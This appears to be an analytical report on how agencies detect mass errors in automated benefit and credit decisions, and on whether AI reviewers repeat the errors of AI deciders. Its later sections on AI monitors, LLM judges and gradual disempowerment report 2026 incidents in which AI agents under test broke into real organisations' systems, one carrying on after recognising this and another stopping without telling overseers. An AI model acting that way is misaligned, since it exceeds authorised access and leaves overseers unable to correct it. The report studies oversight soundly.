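Robodebt offers better evidence about wrong decisions, because a class action settlement later established how many debts were unfounded. Carney calculated from that total that about one false debt in 2,000 reached external review, and believes this is the first such calculation anywhere. At the same rate, the 964 unlawful job-seeker cancellations would have led to about half an external review case on average.

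People who received a Robodebt letter could see the demand, so much of the drop-off in complaints came after people had recognised a problem. DHS required them to go through two internal reviews before they could go to the tribunal, though the law required only one. They also needed a formal "decision" to appeal against, and Carney describes a deliberate practice of refusing to make one, or delaying it if people pressed. Some probably gave up. Nobody knows how many asked for an internal review and went no further, because DHS did not label the cases.

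### Two hundred rulings and no precedent

About 210 first-tier tribunal decisions went against Robodebt, an average of four a month while the scheme ran. In the model's terms, these signals had passed almost every step. The victims had noticed the error, complained and persuaded an independent tribunal member, often on grounds that applied to everyone whose income DHS had averaged.

DHS did not appeal against any of the 210. First-tier hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish its reasons. An appeal would have led to a public hearing and a public ruling, which DHS might have had to apply to every averaged debt. Carney, drawing on the Royal Commission, has no doubt that DHS avoided this on purpose.

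The sums make that plausible. The government eventually repaid or wrote off about $2,200 per debt. If the 210 debts were of average size, accepting defeat in all of them cost less than $500,000, while a general ruling would have put $1.75 billion at risk. Lawyers for an appeal would cost more than $2,200, which could be an innocent reason not to contest one loss, but it is hard to believe after dozens of defeats on the same point.

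Australian departments had long treated tribunal rulings as inconsistent, or as limited to the facts of one case. They were partly right in law, since a first-tier ruling was not binding in other cases. But each new claimant therefore had to win the same argument again, while the program raised as many as 20,000 debts a week.

A company can do much the same by refunding each customer who threatens to sue, which removes the opponents most likely to expose the fault. Even a lawsuit that a court decides may leave the cause in place. Felstiner and colleagues give the example of people injured by a defective product, who may want the manufacturer to change how it makes the product but can usually win only money.

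Australia replaced the tribunal in 2024 and made the new tribunal's president responsible for reporting systemic issues to ministers, agencies and an advisory council. When the president refers an issue, the agency has three months to say what it has done, but nothing guarantees that it will fix the error. The first referral, in December 2024, concerned the way the government assigned earnings to benefit fortnights. In March 2025 the council declined to hold an inquiry. Carney considers the new powers necessary but quite insufficient, because they do little to increase the number of people who reach the tribunal.

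### Records that hide the pattern

When the Royal Commission wanted to count the Robodebt cases that had reached the tribunal, staff had to search the debt files by hand. They looked for long runs of identical fortnightly earnings, which are rare and suggested that income had been averaged. This took a long time, and doing the same for internal reviews was not feasible. An official who suspected a pattern in 2017 would have had to search the files the same way.

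Complaint records at financial firms have similar weaknesses. ASIC's *Insights from internal dispute resolution data reporting* (2024) covers 2.4 million complaints about banking and finance in the year to June 2024. Firms resolved 71% of them on the same day. A quick resolution helps the customer, but an employee who settles a complaint in a few minutes probably doesn't look for others like it.

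The most common label, on 24% of these complaints, was "service-related issues", which can mean a rude employee or an incorrect refund. Another 13% fell under "other transaction-related issues". The most common outcome, a "service-based remedy", can mean that the firm helped one customer or promised to improve its systems, so the figures don't show how often a complaint led to a wider repair. ASIC criticised firms for overusing "other" and was concerned that many had declared no complaints. Firms may keep fuller internal notes, but ASIC does not check that their reports match how they handle complaints.

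The American data on denied claims are no easier to search. Insurers list 36% of the reasons for denial as "Other", and they don't have to report which services they refused. As a result, nobody could tell from the federal figures if an insurer rejected every first test for a vitamin deficiency.

The value of a precise label depends on how many complaints there are. Suppose a bank normally receives 10,000 a month and a new error adds 10, as in the model. The total already varies by about 100 from month to month, so the extra 10 would go unnoticed. If staff sort the complaints into 200 categories of about 50 each, a rise from 50 to 60 still looks like ordinary variation. But if each complaint carries the number of the rule that decided the case, and each of 5,000 rules normally attracts about two complaints a month, a rule with 12 would stand out immediately.

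Flagging more complaints would not work as well. If staff flagged half of all complaints, the bank would have about 5,000 flags a month, and five of them would concern the error.

### Savings and the incubation period

Robodebt began with officials trying to meet savings targets, according to Carney. A false debt that somebody pays looks the same in the accounts as a real overpayment that the government recovers, so the program appeared more successful as it raised more false debts. The low rate of appeals can also mislead managers, who may take silence for agreement.

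Financial incentives only partly explain why errors go unnoticed. An error in Commonwealth Bank's overdraft calculator exposed the bank itself to bad debts, and the bank still took 50 months to find it.

The British sociologist Barry Turner studied a similar delay before physical disasters. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), he described an incubation period in which signs of trouble accumulate unnoticed until an event sets off the disaster. *Barry Turner*, a review of his work, lists reasons people miss or misread these signs, including rigid beliefs, "decoy" problems that distract from a bigger one, and disregard for complaints from outsiders. Choo (2008), in *Organizational Disasters*, adds that organisations may filter warnings out before anyone acts on them.

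In 1966, a tip of mining waste slid onto the Welsh mining village of Aberfan. According to a University of Oxford article on the research of Iain McLean, a professor of politics, the waste had built up over underground springs on the ridge above the village for 50 years, and numerous warnings about the tip had been ignored.

The British pension underpayments fit Turner's description well. DWP's focus on overpayments looks like a decoy, and the department told some pensioners who asked about their money that nothing was wrong. Robodebt fits less well, because Turner's incubation period consists of events that people fail to notice or misunderstand, and at least some officials understood Robodebt's legal problem.

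An unstable tip eventually slides and everybody finds out, but a long-running error in automated decisions may never cause such an event. Mara could receive $25 too little every fortnight until she retires. The danger doesn't have to build up either. *Drifting into failure* (2014) describes incubation as a period of gradually increasing risk, but Mara's program was making its full error on the first night. Something outside the process, such as a new manager or a reporter's questions, may have to end the delay.

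Turner's idea is easier to apply in hindsight. Investigators know which warnings mattered and can go back to find them. The clerk who received one of those warnings may have had 50 other complaints to answer that day, most of them unrelated to any systemic error.

### Acting on one complaint

In ASIC's 2018 data, firms that found a breach through complaints mostly began to investigate after only one or two.

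One complaint can be enough if staff ask why the decision was wrong and then search for other people affected by the same error. The official who corrected Mara's award had already noted that the system had halved her monthly pay. A list of everyone paid monthly would have revealed the other cases without a second complaint. Unlike counting flags, this method avoids most of the losses in the model, but it still requires a victim to notice the error and an employee to ask what caused it.

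An organisation can also seek complaints. Felstiner and colleagues mention shops that ask buyers for complaints and employers who provide an anonymous suggestion box, but they call this unusual. One reason may be that seeking complaints makes an organisation look bad. ASIC points out that a firm that welcomes complaints may record more than a comparable firm with poor procedures. ASIC planned to publish complaint figures for individual firms in 2025, which could discourage honest recording, but it also planned to name the firms that declared no complaints.

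Governments have occasionally acted on a single ruling too. In 2024 a senior tribunal panel found that the Australian government had apparently assigned a claimant's earnings to the wrong benefit fortnights. The government suspended recovery of the affected overpayments, reasonably promptly in Carney's view. The Commonwealth Ombudsman had already published a report on the practice in August 2023, but the ruling came from an authoritative panel soon after the Royal Commission and would have been difficult to dismiss as one claimant's luck. In Britain, where Universal Credit had a similar problem with the timing of earnings, the government successfully argued that rebuilding the system would cost too much.

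### Re-checking decisions at random

Random re-checking is a kind of police patrol. An office picks some finished decisions at random, and a second person decides each one again. Similarly, Felstiner and colleagues note that researchers could identify house buyers with unfair loan contracts by reading the contracts, whether or not the buyers felt wronged.

Suppose the agency in the model makes 100,000 decisions a month, gets 1,000 of them wrong, and re-checks 100 of the 100,000. On average, one of the re-checked decisions will be wrong each month. If the checkers recognise every wrong decision they see, they will find the first after about a month, compared with five months for the first flag from a complaint. If they recognise only one in five, both methods take about five months.

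When only 1% of victims notice an error, the first flag takes 100 months, while perfect checkers still need about one month. But if only 100 decisions in a million are wrong, even perfect checkers making 100 checks a month will take more than eight years on average to find an error. Someone must also ask whether an error in the sample has a wider cause, which DWP did not do with the pension errors it found.

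What the checkers can find depends on what they use to decide the case again:

| What the checker does | Monthly pay halved (Mara) | Payroll record belongs to someone else | A year's pay averaged (Tom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the program again | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Calculates by hand, using the agency's manual and the record on file | Finds it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Works from the claimant's own documents and the Act | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it, if she reads the Act correctly |

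A checker who recalculates Mara's case from the manual will find the error, because the manual is right and only the code is wrong. In Tom's case the error is in the manual's instruction to average, so the same checker will confirm the false debt and mark the decision as correct.

Re-checking decisions from the Act and the claimant's documents is slower and needs better-qualified staff. The organisation must also want to know the answer. Carney accepts that internal processes, including random sample audits, can detect more problems than any tribunal, but he thinks relying on them takes "heroic optimism" about a bureaucracy's willingness to correct itself. He would add regular performance audits by an outside body.

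A larger sample does not help if the checkers use the same wrong rule as the program, and it can add to everyone's misplaced confidence. If competent checkers re-decide 1,000 random cases and find no mistakes, the agency can normally be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of its decisions are wrong. But if the checkers average Tom's pay as the program did, they could find no mistakes even if every case like his involved a false debt.

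## Whether AI reviewers miss the same errors as AI deciders

When one AI system decides claims and another reviews them, the reviewer can also make the same mistake as the decider and so fail to catch it. If their errors are correlated because of a shared cause, such as similar training data or the same faulty manual, the review adds little.

### The chance that both miss an error

Suppose a decider gets a case wrong with probability *m*, and a reviewer would get it wrong with the same probability. If they err independently, both are wrong with probability *m*². *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026), a specification for modelling organisations of people and AI agents, adds a shared cause in a simple way. With probability ρ, all the agents on a task share one draw, so they are right or wrong together. Otherwise each errs independently. The chance that both miss the error is then

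ρ*m* + (1 − ρ)*m*² = *m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

and ρ is the correlation between their misses. For two agents with equal error rates, the right-hand side holds whatever causes the correlation.

If *m* is 0.1, both miss the error 1% of the time at ρ = 0, 6.4% at ρ = 0.6 and 10% at ρ = 1. So at ρ = 0.6, the reviewer lets through 64% of the decider's errors.

Adding further reviewers of the same kind barely helps. In the shared-draw model, *k* agents all miss an error with probability ρ*m* + (1 − ρ)*m*^*k*:

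| Agents, including the decider | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 6.4% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 6.04% | 10% |
| 10 | Almost 0% | 6.0% | 10% |

At ρ = 0.6, no number of reviewers gets the figure below 6%.

### Why a misread rule gets past the review

The average correlation between two systems' errors doesn't show which errors survive review. Suppose one AI system decides an agency's 100,000 claims and another reviews them, and both misread a rule that covers 2,000 of the claims. On the other 98,000, each system independently makes errors 2% of the time, or 1,960 errors. The reviewer catches all but about 39 of the decider's independent errors, but none of the 2,000 caused by the misread rule. The correlation between the two systems' errors across all claims is about 0.5. Review removes nearly half of the decider's errors, but about 98% of those that remain come from the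 misread rule.

Running the same model several times can remove slips, because its output varies a little from run to run. It is less likely to remove a misreading, which usually comes from the model's training or the text it was given, since neither changes between runs.

Two reviewers can also miss the same errors without having any training in common, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose one error in ten is in a hard case, and each reviewer independently misses 91% of those errors and 1% of the rest. Each misses 10% overall. If every error were equally likely to be missed, 1% would get past both reviewers, but here 8.3% do.

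The experiment closest to a rule engine like Mara's is about writing programs. In 1986 Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities independently write the same missile-defence program from one specification, and found that the programs failed together more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated this in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* with 69 combinations of AI coding tool, model and programming language. They kept the 48 programs that passed 200 trial cases and ran them on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of these inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from parts of the specification that were especially hard or ambiguous, and programs from different companies' tools had the same bugs.

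But the programs did not all share the same bugs. When Ron and colleagues let three programs vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. An ambiguous passage seems to mislead some readers and not others, so a second reading can help. It would not have helped Tom, because the instruction to average his pay was not ambiguous.

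### Evidence from multiple-choice tests

Much of the early evidence on whether language models share errors comes from exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to one set of 12,032 questions and of 71 models to another set of 14,042. When two models both got a question in the first set wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. In the second set, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random guessing.

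Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

These percentages describe how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, while ρ describes how often both are wrong on the same question. Both matter for a reviewer. If the decider wrongly awards Mara $225 and the reviewer wrongly works out $240, the disagreement can still alert somebody. When the decision is yes or no, two wrong answers always agree, so there is no disagreement to notice.

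In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models agree, including on wrong answers, and subtracted the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce. Across 130 models, those that scored higher on tests also made mistakes that were more alike.

They then had nine models mark the free-text answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. The markers gave higher scores to models more like themselves, even after the researchers allowed for the models' real accuracy. One Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model right on 71% of the questions and a Llama model right on 67%, though on the multiple-choice version the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Part of the explanation may be that a marker that holds a false belief will mark that belief as correct. Goel and colleagues point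 out that they found a correlation and did not show that similarity causes the bias. The models they tested are also old now.

Exams resemble adjudication only loosely, because the options are fixed, the right answer is known, and the model has no file to read or Act to consult. Each exam question also appears only once, whereas an agency has to answer nearly the same question thousands of times. The correlation between two models' exam errors is therefore a better guide to how many *rules* both would misread than to how many claims both would get wrong. Suppose an agency has 1,000 rules, *m* is 0.1 and ρ is 0.6. The decider misreads 100 rules. The reviewer reads 36 of those correctly and could object to the first claim it sees under each. It shares the other 64 misreadings and could approve every claim decided under them.

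The résumé test in Kim and colleagues' study looks more like casework. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the résumé-job pairs. For two models from different companies, the differences between each model's ratings and the human ratings typically had a correlation of about 0.65. But fitness for a job is partly a matter of opinion, so some of that correlation could reflect the human raters' quirks.

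### Judges that apply written criteria

Developers now often use a language model as a "judge" to grade other models' work. Several studies from 2026 have tested groups of these judges, usually by calculating how many independent judges a group is equivalent to. A group of *n* judges with an average error correlation of ρ is equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent judges.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, which is a little like asking whether a fact satisfies a rule. The right answer for each of 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked judges which of two chatbot replies was better.

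| Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on the same 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong about 9% of the time. In about half of their shared errors, they marked a contradiction where most people did not. Some of these items also divided the human annotators, so a "wrong" answer sometimes matched the minority view.

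The three strong models in Hossain and colleagues' test were right about 92% of the time, far more often than the small ones, but they shared more of the errors they made. With a miss rate (*m*) of 0.08 and an error correlation (ρ) of 0.56, the joint-miss formula gives a 4.8% chance that two models both miss an error. That is 7.4 times the rate for independent judges, close to the 7.7 times that Hossain and colleagues measured. Using a reviewer from another company made little difference. Strong models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three Gemini models.

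A weaker reviewer's errors were more independent of the decider's. The correlation between a strong model's errors and a small model's was only 0.07, although the small models were wrong on 34% of the pairs. On those figures, a strong decider and a weak reviewer would both be wrong about 3.6% of the time, less often than two strong models. But the weak reviewer would also dispute correct decisions in about 30% of all cases, compared with 3% for a strong reviewer. An agency would need a good way to settle those disputes, and staff might soon stop reading them if most were false alarms.

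*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* comes closest to adjudication, because its judges applied written criteria to one piece of work at a time, such as a chemistry answer or a learner's essay. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared ordinary language models with "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation, in the hope that such different designs would make different errors. On the 84 items where one decision model, Jev, was most confident in a wrong answer, three language models gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50%. For a second decision model, the figures were 87% and 48%. More expensive language models repeated the errors almost as often.

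Many of those errors are open to dispute. Of Jev's 72 most confident errors on items that several people had rated, 62 were on items the raters disagreed about. Rao and Callison-Burch tentatively suggest that the raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out. If so, the models all made the same mistake because they all lacked the same information. Agencies also have unwritten conventions that experienced officials know, and an AI decider and an AI reviewer would both be missing that information.

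### When a model favours its own work

If the same model decides and reviews, it may also prefer its own output. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) defines this self-preference as the extra probability that a judge favours its own inferior answer over a similarly inferior answer from another model. The comparison is necessary because a judge may approve its own wrong answer only because the question is hard for it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses a related difficulty with judges that favour models from their own family, since those models sometimes do give better answers.

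If an AI reviewer misses errors only because it favors its own model's output, an agency could fix the problem by using a reviewer from another supplier. Changing suppliers would do little about mistakes that both models would make anyway.

### One algorithm for many deciders

Concern about shared errors predates AI reviewers. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modeled two firms that hire from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms hire one after the other, in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate remaining on its list.

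If two firms hire using the same algorithm, the second firm has to take the second name on the same list. With a separate ranking, its first choice would often be someone else, who would on average be better than a second choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly general conditions and without any shock or bug, the algorithm can be the better option for each firm whatever the other does, yet the two firms together hire worse people than if both had kept their human evaluators.

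The practical harm may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a serious risk there. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, firms did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model and best when they used the newest models, whose accuracy more than made up for their similarity.

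Some individuals can still be rejected by every firm. When 20 simulated firms each used a different model to choose the top quarter of applicants for interviews, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen at random, only 0.3% would have been left out. Some of the rejected résumés were presumably poor, so not all of the difference is error. Equifax's wrong credit scores could have had a similar effect.

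The theory concerns organisations that make decisions in parallel, where each still benefits somewhat from an accurate algorithm. A reviewer, by contrast, adds nothing if it always agrees with the decider, however accurate both are.

### When a second reviewer did catch errors

Some designers expect AI reviewers to do much better. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) proposes separate critics for plans, code, outputs and methods, each with "distinct failure modes". The design depends on the critics failing in different ways.

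In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) found some evidence that different AI systems miss different errors. He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI systems. The best system caught 71, and all eleven together caught 93. Running the same model three times revealed no more errors, so the gain came from using different systems.

Even so, the systems were far from independent. If they had been, the chance of all eleven missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500, yet all eleven missed the same seven errors. All seven were omissions, made by Litvak deleting something the paper should have contained. This weakness is worrying for adjudication, because leaving out an exception is also an omission, and so is failing to consider a discretion, as in the Australian job-seeker cancellations.

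The best system made 512 comments to catch its 71 errors, and nobody checked how many of the other comments were right. A language model also did the scoring, and a person only spot-checked it.

Reviewers of different kinds can complement each other better than reviewers of the same kind. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), AI and human reviewers of data analyses found largely different problems. The AI reviewers caught technical errors that people often overlooked, while people were better at interpreting the statistics and applying knowledge of the subject. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an audit of 340 statistical claims in which a person and an AI agent agreed on 86%. A third check, which covered only the disagreements, found errors on both sides but could not find errors that the person and the agent shared.

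AI agents also correct each other in practice. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) followed teams of people and agents through three experiments, and 40% to 55% of the corrections involved more than one AI agent. These figures again cover only errors that somebody noticed.

Checking may also be easier than deciding. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) reports that models are typically better at picking a good answer from several candidates than at producing one. This should help a reviewer spot arithmetic errors, but it helps less when the rule itself is wrong, as in Tom's case. An AI reviewer that worked from the payslips and the Act might do better, but none of these experiments tested that on real benefit claims.

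### People who follow the machine

A human reviewer does not share a model's training, but she usually sees its answer before forming her own and may accept it too readily, a tendency known as automation bias. *Recursive Organization Improvement* gives an AI reviewer a probability η of copying the decision in front of it, and the same arithmetic works for a person. If she copies with probability η and otherwise judges independently, both are wrong with probability η*m* + (1 − η)*m*², which is the joint-miss formula with η in place of ρ. A person who copies 60% of the time therefore misses as many of the machine's errors as an AI reviewer with a correlation of 0.6.

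Some of the earlier cases look like deference to the computer. Michigan's investigators often let through fraud findings based on averaged wages, and Citron observed that hearing officers tend to presume the computer is right. But the averaged figure, rather than the program's fraud finding, may have misled the Michigan investigators, and it could have misled someone who didn't trust computers at all.

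People also share errors when no machine is involved. The Dutch Council of State upheld the tax administration's all-or-nothing reading of the law for years, although its judges could read the Act for themselves. Kohli found that people were more independent than his nine models, but not fully independent. The people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, depending on the dataset, and the models to between 2.2 and 2.5.

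Goel and colleagues expect people to defer more to AI oversight as models' mistakes become harder to find, though they did not test this. An agency could measure deference among its own reviewers by hiding the machine's answer from half of them. If reviewers who saw a wrong answer approved it more often than the others reached it on their own, the difference would indicate how much they were deferring to the machine.

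## What the record predicts for organisations run by AI

An agency can measure how far its reviewers defer to a machine only while it still has human reviewers. In an AI-run organisation, AI systems make, carry out and check most decisions, with few people in between. Past errors support a pessimistic argument about how long such an organisation would take to notice its own mistakes:

1. Staff who saw individual cases, together with victims, noticed most past mass errors.
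2. An AI-run organisation has fewer such staff.
3. Its AI checkers share faults with its AI deciders.
4. Outsiders can find an error only if the harm is visible and the reasons for the decision are readable.

Therefore detection lags will lengthen, and outsiders will make more of the discoveries.

Even if every premise is true, the conclusion should be that outsiders will find the visible errors and the silent ones will last longer. Outsiders depend on visible harm to find errors, so they can't take over the discovery of silent ones. For example, probably nobody will notice Mara's missing $25 if no employee does.

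Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a much broader version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because of deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because they need human labour and thought. They expect both influences to weaken if AI replaces the labour. On a smaller scale, a benefits office that hired clerks to process claims also got people who might notice an odd one.

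The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect people to keep control of AI much as they have kept control of other machines, with more and more jobs devoted to controlling it.

### What losing the staff would cost

Staff were the first to notice only three of the errors compared earlier. Lawyers were the first to notice the same number, and an AI-run organisation can still hire lawyers. ASIC's data are stronger evidence for the value of staff, because employees of the business unit concerned found 46% of the breaches. But those employees were slow to find them, and they were also the people closest to the work, so the figure may be weak evidence of how much they were needed.

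Removing a channel that makes 46% of the discoveries would increase ASIC's mean lag from 1,517 days to about 2,800, or from just over four years to nearly eight. This rough estimate assumes that each channel has a constant daily chance of finding an error, and that the mean lag is one divided by the sum of those chances. Without the channel, 54% of the original chance remains, so the new mean is 1,517 / 0.54.

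The true figure could be lower if customers would soon have reported the errors that staff found, or higher if only staff could have seen them. The calculation also assumes that nothing replaces the staff. An AI monitor that found errors at the same rate would bring the mean back to 1,517 days, and a better one would lower it. The pessimistic argument therefore also depends on the replacement being worse than the staff at finding errors.

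### Fewer people, looking at different things

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to reduce the number of human staff. A company that insists on strict human oversight will be slower and more expensive than one that doesn't, and AI labour may in any case become too fast, large and complex for people to oversee.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with part of this. They think that if a company makes a person approve every decision, either that person will approve decisions without properly checking them or the company will lose out to a less safe competitor. They recommend audits, live monitoring and systems that pass uncertain cases to people. They expect companies to adopt these measures mainly because of market pressure, since poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. One of their examples is self-driving cars, where Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads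 the industry, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence.

But a crash is expensive for the company that causes it. Underpaying pensions saves the government money, and the double interest that Commonwealth Bank charged was income for years. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that companies neglect safety when somebody else bears the cost, and that customers find safety hard to judge. By that reasoning, the market would reward an organisation for finding errors that lose it money or damage its reputation, but would do little about silent errors that hurt only its customers.

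*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that accounts such as Kulveit's combine a gradual loss of human influence with uninterrupted technical progress. A series of expensive public failures might interrupt that progress, but an error could not do so while it remained unnoticed.

The number of staff may matter less than what they look at. If 100 officers each decide 1,000 claims a year from a shared manual, and the manual contains a mistake that affects one claim in 1,000, each officer will meet it about once a year and may take it for an oddity. Suppose a program that makes the same mistake replaces them, and five officers stay to re-decide 5,000 random claims a year from the original documents. They will see about five affected claims, with a 99% chance of seeing at least one. If they sit together and ask what caused each wrong decision, they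 could easily do better than the hundred did. If they watch totals on a screen instead, they will probably miss the mistake, because an error in one claim in 1,000 barely changes the totals.

### Replaying the decisions

AI reviewers repeat many of the errors of the systems they check, especially misread rules. But a reviewer can test a system without deciding the case again itself, by changing one fact in an old case, rerunning the program and seeing whether the answer changes as it should.

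Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that algorithms can be audited for discrimination in decisions such as hiring and bail. They accept that nobody can tell what an algorithm will do by reading its code, but their main point is that anyone with access can run it and check how its decision would have differed if an applicant's details had been different. A human decision-maker can't reliably say how her own decision would have differed, because she may lie or may not know why she chose as she did.

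The method works just as well for some of the errors in benefits and credit:

| Error | Fact to change in the replay | Correct response | Actual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara's halved pay | Her employer pays the same yearly wage fortnightly | The award stays the same | The award rises from $225 to $250 |
| Dev's missing rent | He declares no rent instead of $1,200 | His surplus rises by $1,200 | His surplus stays at $1,600 |
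| Tom's averaged pay | He never takes the job he found after he stopped claiming | The debt stays the same | The debt falls from $4,550 to nothing |
| Job-seeker cancellations | The person missed a morning appointment but came that afternoon | An official considers it before cancelling | The cancellation goes ahead once the official has rejected the excuse |

The tester needs to know only which facts should affect the decision, not the right answer to the case, so these tests can expose errors that a second decider would repeat. They are weakest against mistakes of law. Both agencies thought the job-seeker cancellations were still lawful after the 2022 amendment, so a replay would have produced the results they expected.

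Language models also complicate the method, because their answers can vary from run to run. Suppose a model approves a claim in 70% of runs, and in 60% after one fact changes. With 100 runs of each version, the margin of error on the difference is about 13 percentage points, so the 10-point gap could be due to chance. With 1,000 runs of each, the margin falls to about four points, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

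Replay also depends on records. Kleinberg and colleagues would require organisations to keep every component of an algorithm, including its training data, and warn that without such safeguards discrimination could become an even harder problem. An agency that rents its model may find that the supplier has withdrawn the old version.

In two recent cases, AI developers already had evidence of their systems' dangerous actions in their records. The records made the search fast but didn't make it start sooner. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later ran a review tool from its own products on recordings of some of the tests, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the tool would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The same month, the AI developer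 Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) says that within two days the company had found three break-ins by its models, the earliest dating from April.

### Whether an AI agent would speak up

An AI agent might report faults more readily than an employee because, unlike the whistleblowers Dyck and colleagues studied, it has no career to protect. It could also attach a note to every doubtful decision, naming the rule involved. If it wrongly queried 1% of 100,000 correct decisions a month, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms. Across 5,000 rules, that is an average of one alarm for every five rules, so 50 queries about a single rule would stand out.

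There is little evidence on whether agents report the problems they notice. Anthropic's three incidents involved three different models, each of which saw signs that it had left the exercise and reached a real organisation's systems. The oldest recognised this in all four of its runs and carried on. Another convinced itself again that everything was simulated. The newest concluded that its target was real and stopped. But neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew that the models had internet access until the review in July, so even the model that stopped had not alerted them. Google says its Gemini model also stopped by itself in three similar cases. If an agent stops without telling anyone, it limits the damage, but the cause remains for the next run.

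Anthropic had told these models to win a security exercise, not to look for faults, and it cautions against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. A reviewer instructed to report faults could do much better. It would still report only what it recognised as wrong, and a model that has misread a rule would not recognise the resulting errors. Its reports might also not reach the people who need to read them, just as Palmen's memo, though clear, stayed in the division.

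Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a more encouraging case, in which AI-assisted detection, using language models to sort security signals, first revealed the July attack. The AI checker found something important while doing a different job from the systems it was watching. However, it was looking for departures from normal activity, and a program that has misread a rule since its first night shows no such departure, because the error has always been part of its normal activity.

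### Complaints that a machine can read

Newer systems can read the letters people send about them, which older benefit programs could not do. This is a good reason not to assume that the past record will hold for organisations run by AI. Services Australia's *How we use Artificial Intelligence* describes data science techniques that help staff understand customer feedback, and a tool that identifies themes in the questions people ask the agency's digital assistants.

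In the earlier model with invented numbers, a silent error took 1,000 months on average to collect ten flags. If staff flagged 50% of complaints instead of 2%, it would take 40 months. A machine that read every complaint and searched for similar ones might do about as well.

Whether an AI catches an error depends largely on how it checks the complaint. If it compares Tom's letter with the agency's manual, it will find that the program averaged his pay exactly as the manual requires and file the complaint as unfounded. The share of complaints flagged for such an error could be close to zero, with no eccentric human there to disagree. Reading the complaints was not enough in Robodebt either, where tribunal members upheld them but the department declined to act on the rulings.

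AI could also make the reasons for decisions easier to read, and people outside the organisation could use their own AI systems to check them. A letter that told Mara "we counted your pay as $650 a fortnight" would let her compare the figure with her payslip, which a friendly paragraph about her circumstances would not. Joan, the underpaid pensioner, might discover the error by giving her details to an AI system and asking whether £50 a week is right, but only if she thought to ask.

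Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state living mainly off taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented. If they are right, the public could notice an error quickly and still fail to get it stopped, which would lengthen the response lag rather than the detection lag. Robodebt ran for almost three years after the public criticism of late 2016, which suggests that voters and courts are slow even now.

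### Four groups of incidents in 2026

Four groups of break-ins by AI agents during training or testing provide a first, small sample of how long problems go unnoticed when AI systems do the work. The break-ins were unauthorised actions rather than mistakes in deciding cases, and a break-in gives security staff something definite to look for.

| Incident | Began | Developer recognised it | Affected organisation knew | Public |
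|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests | April | 24 July | 27 July, where Anthropic could reach it | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini | May | By late July (?) | Unknown | 18 September |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 11 September | 24 September |
| Hugging Face | About 9 to 13 July | 20 July | By 16 July | 16 July |

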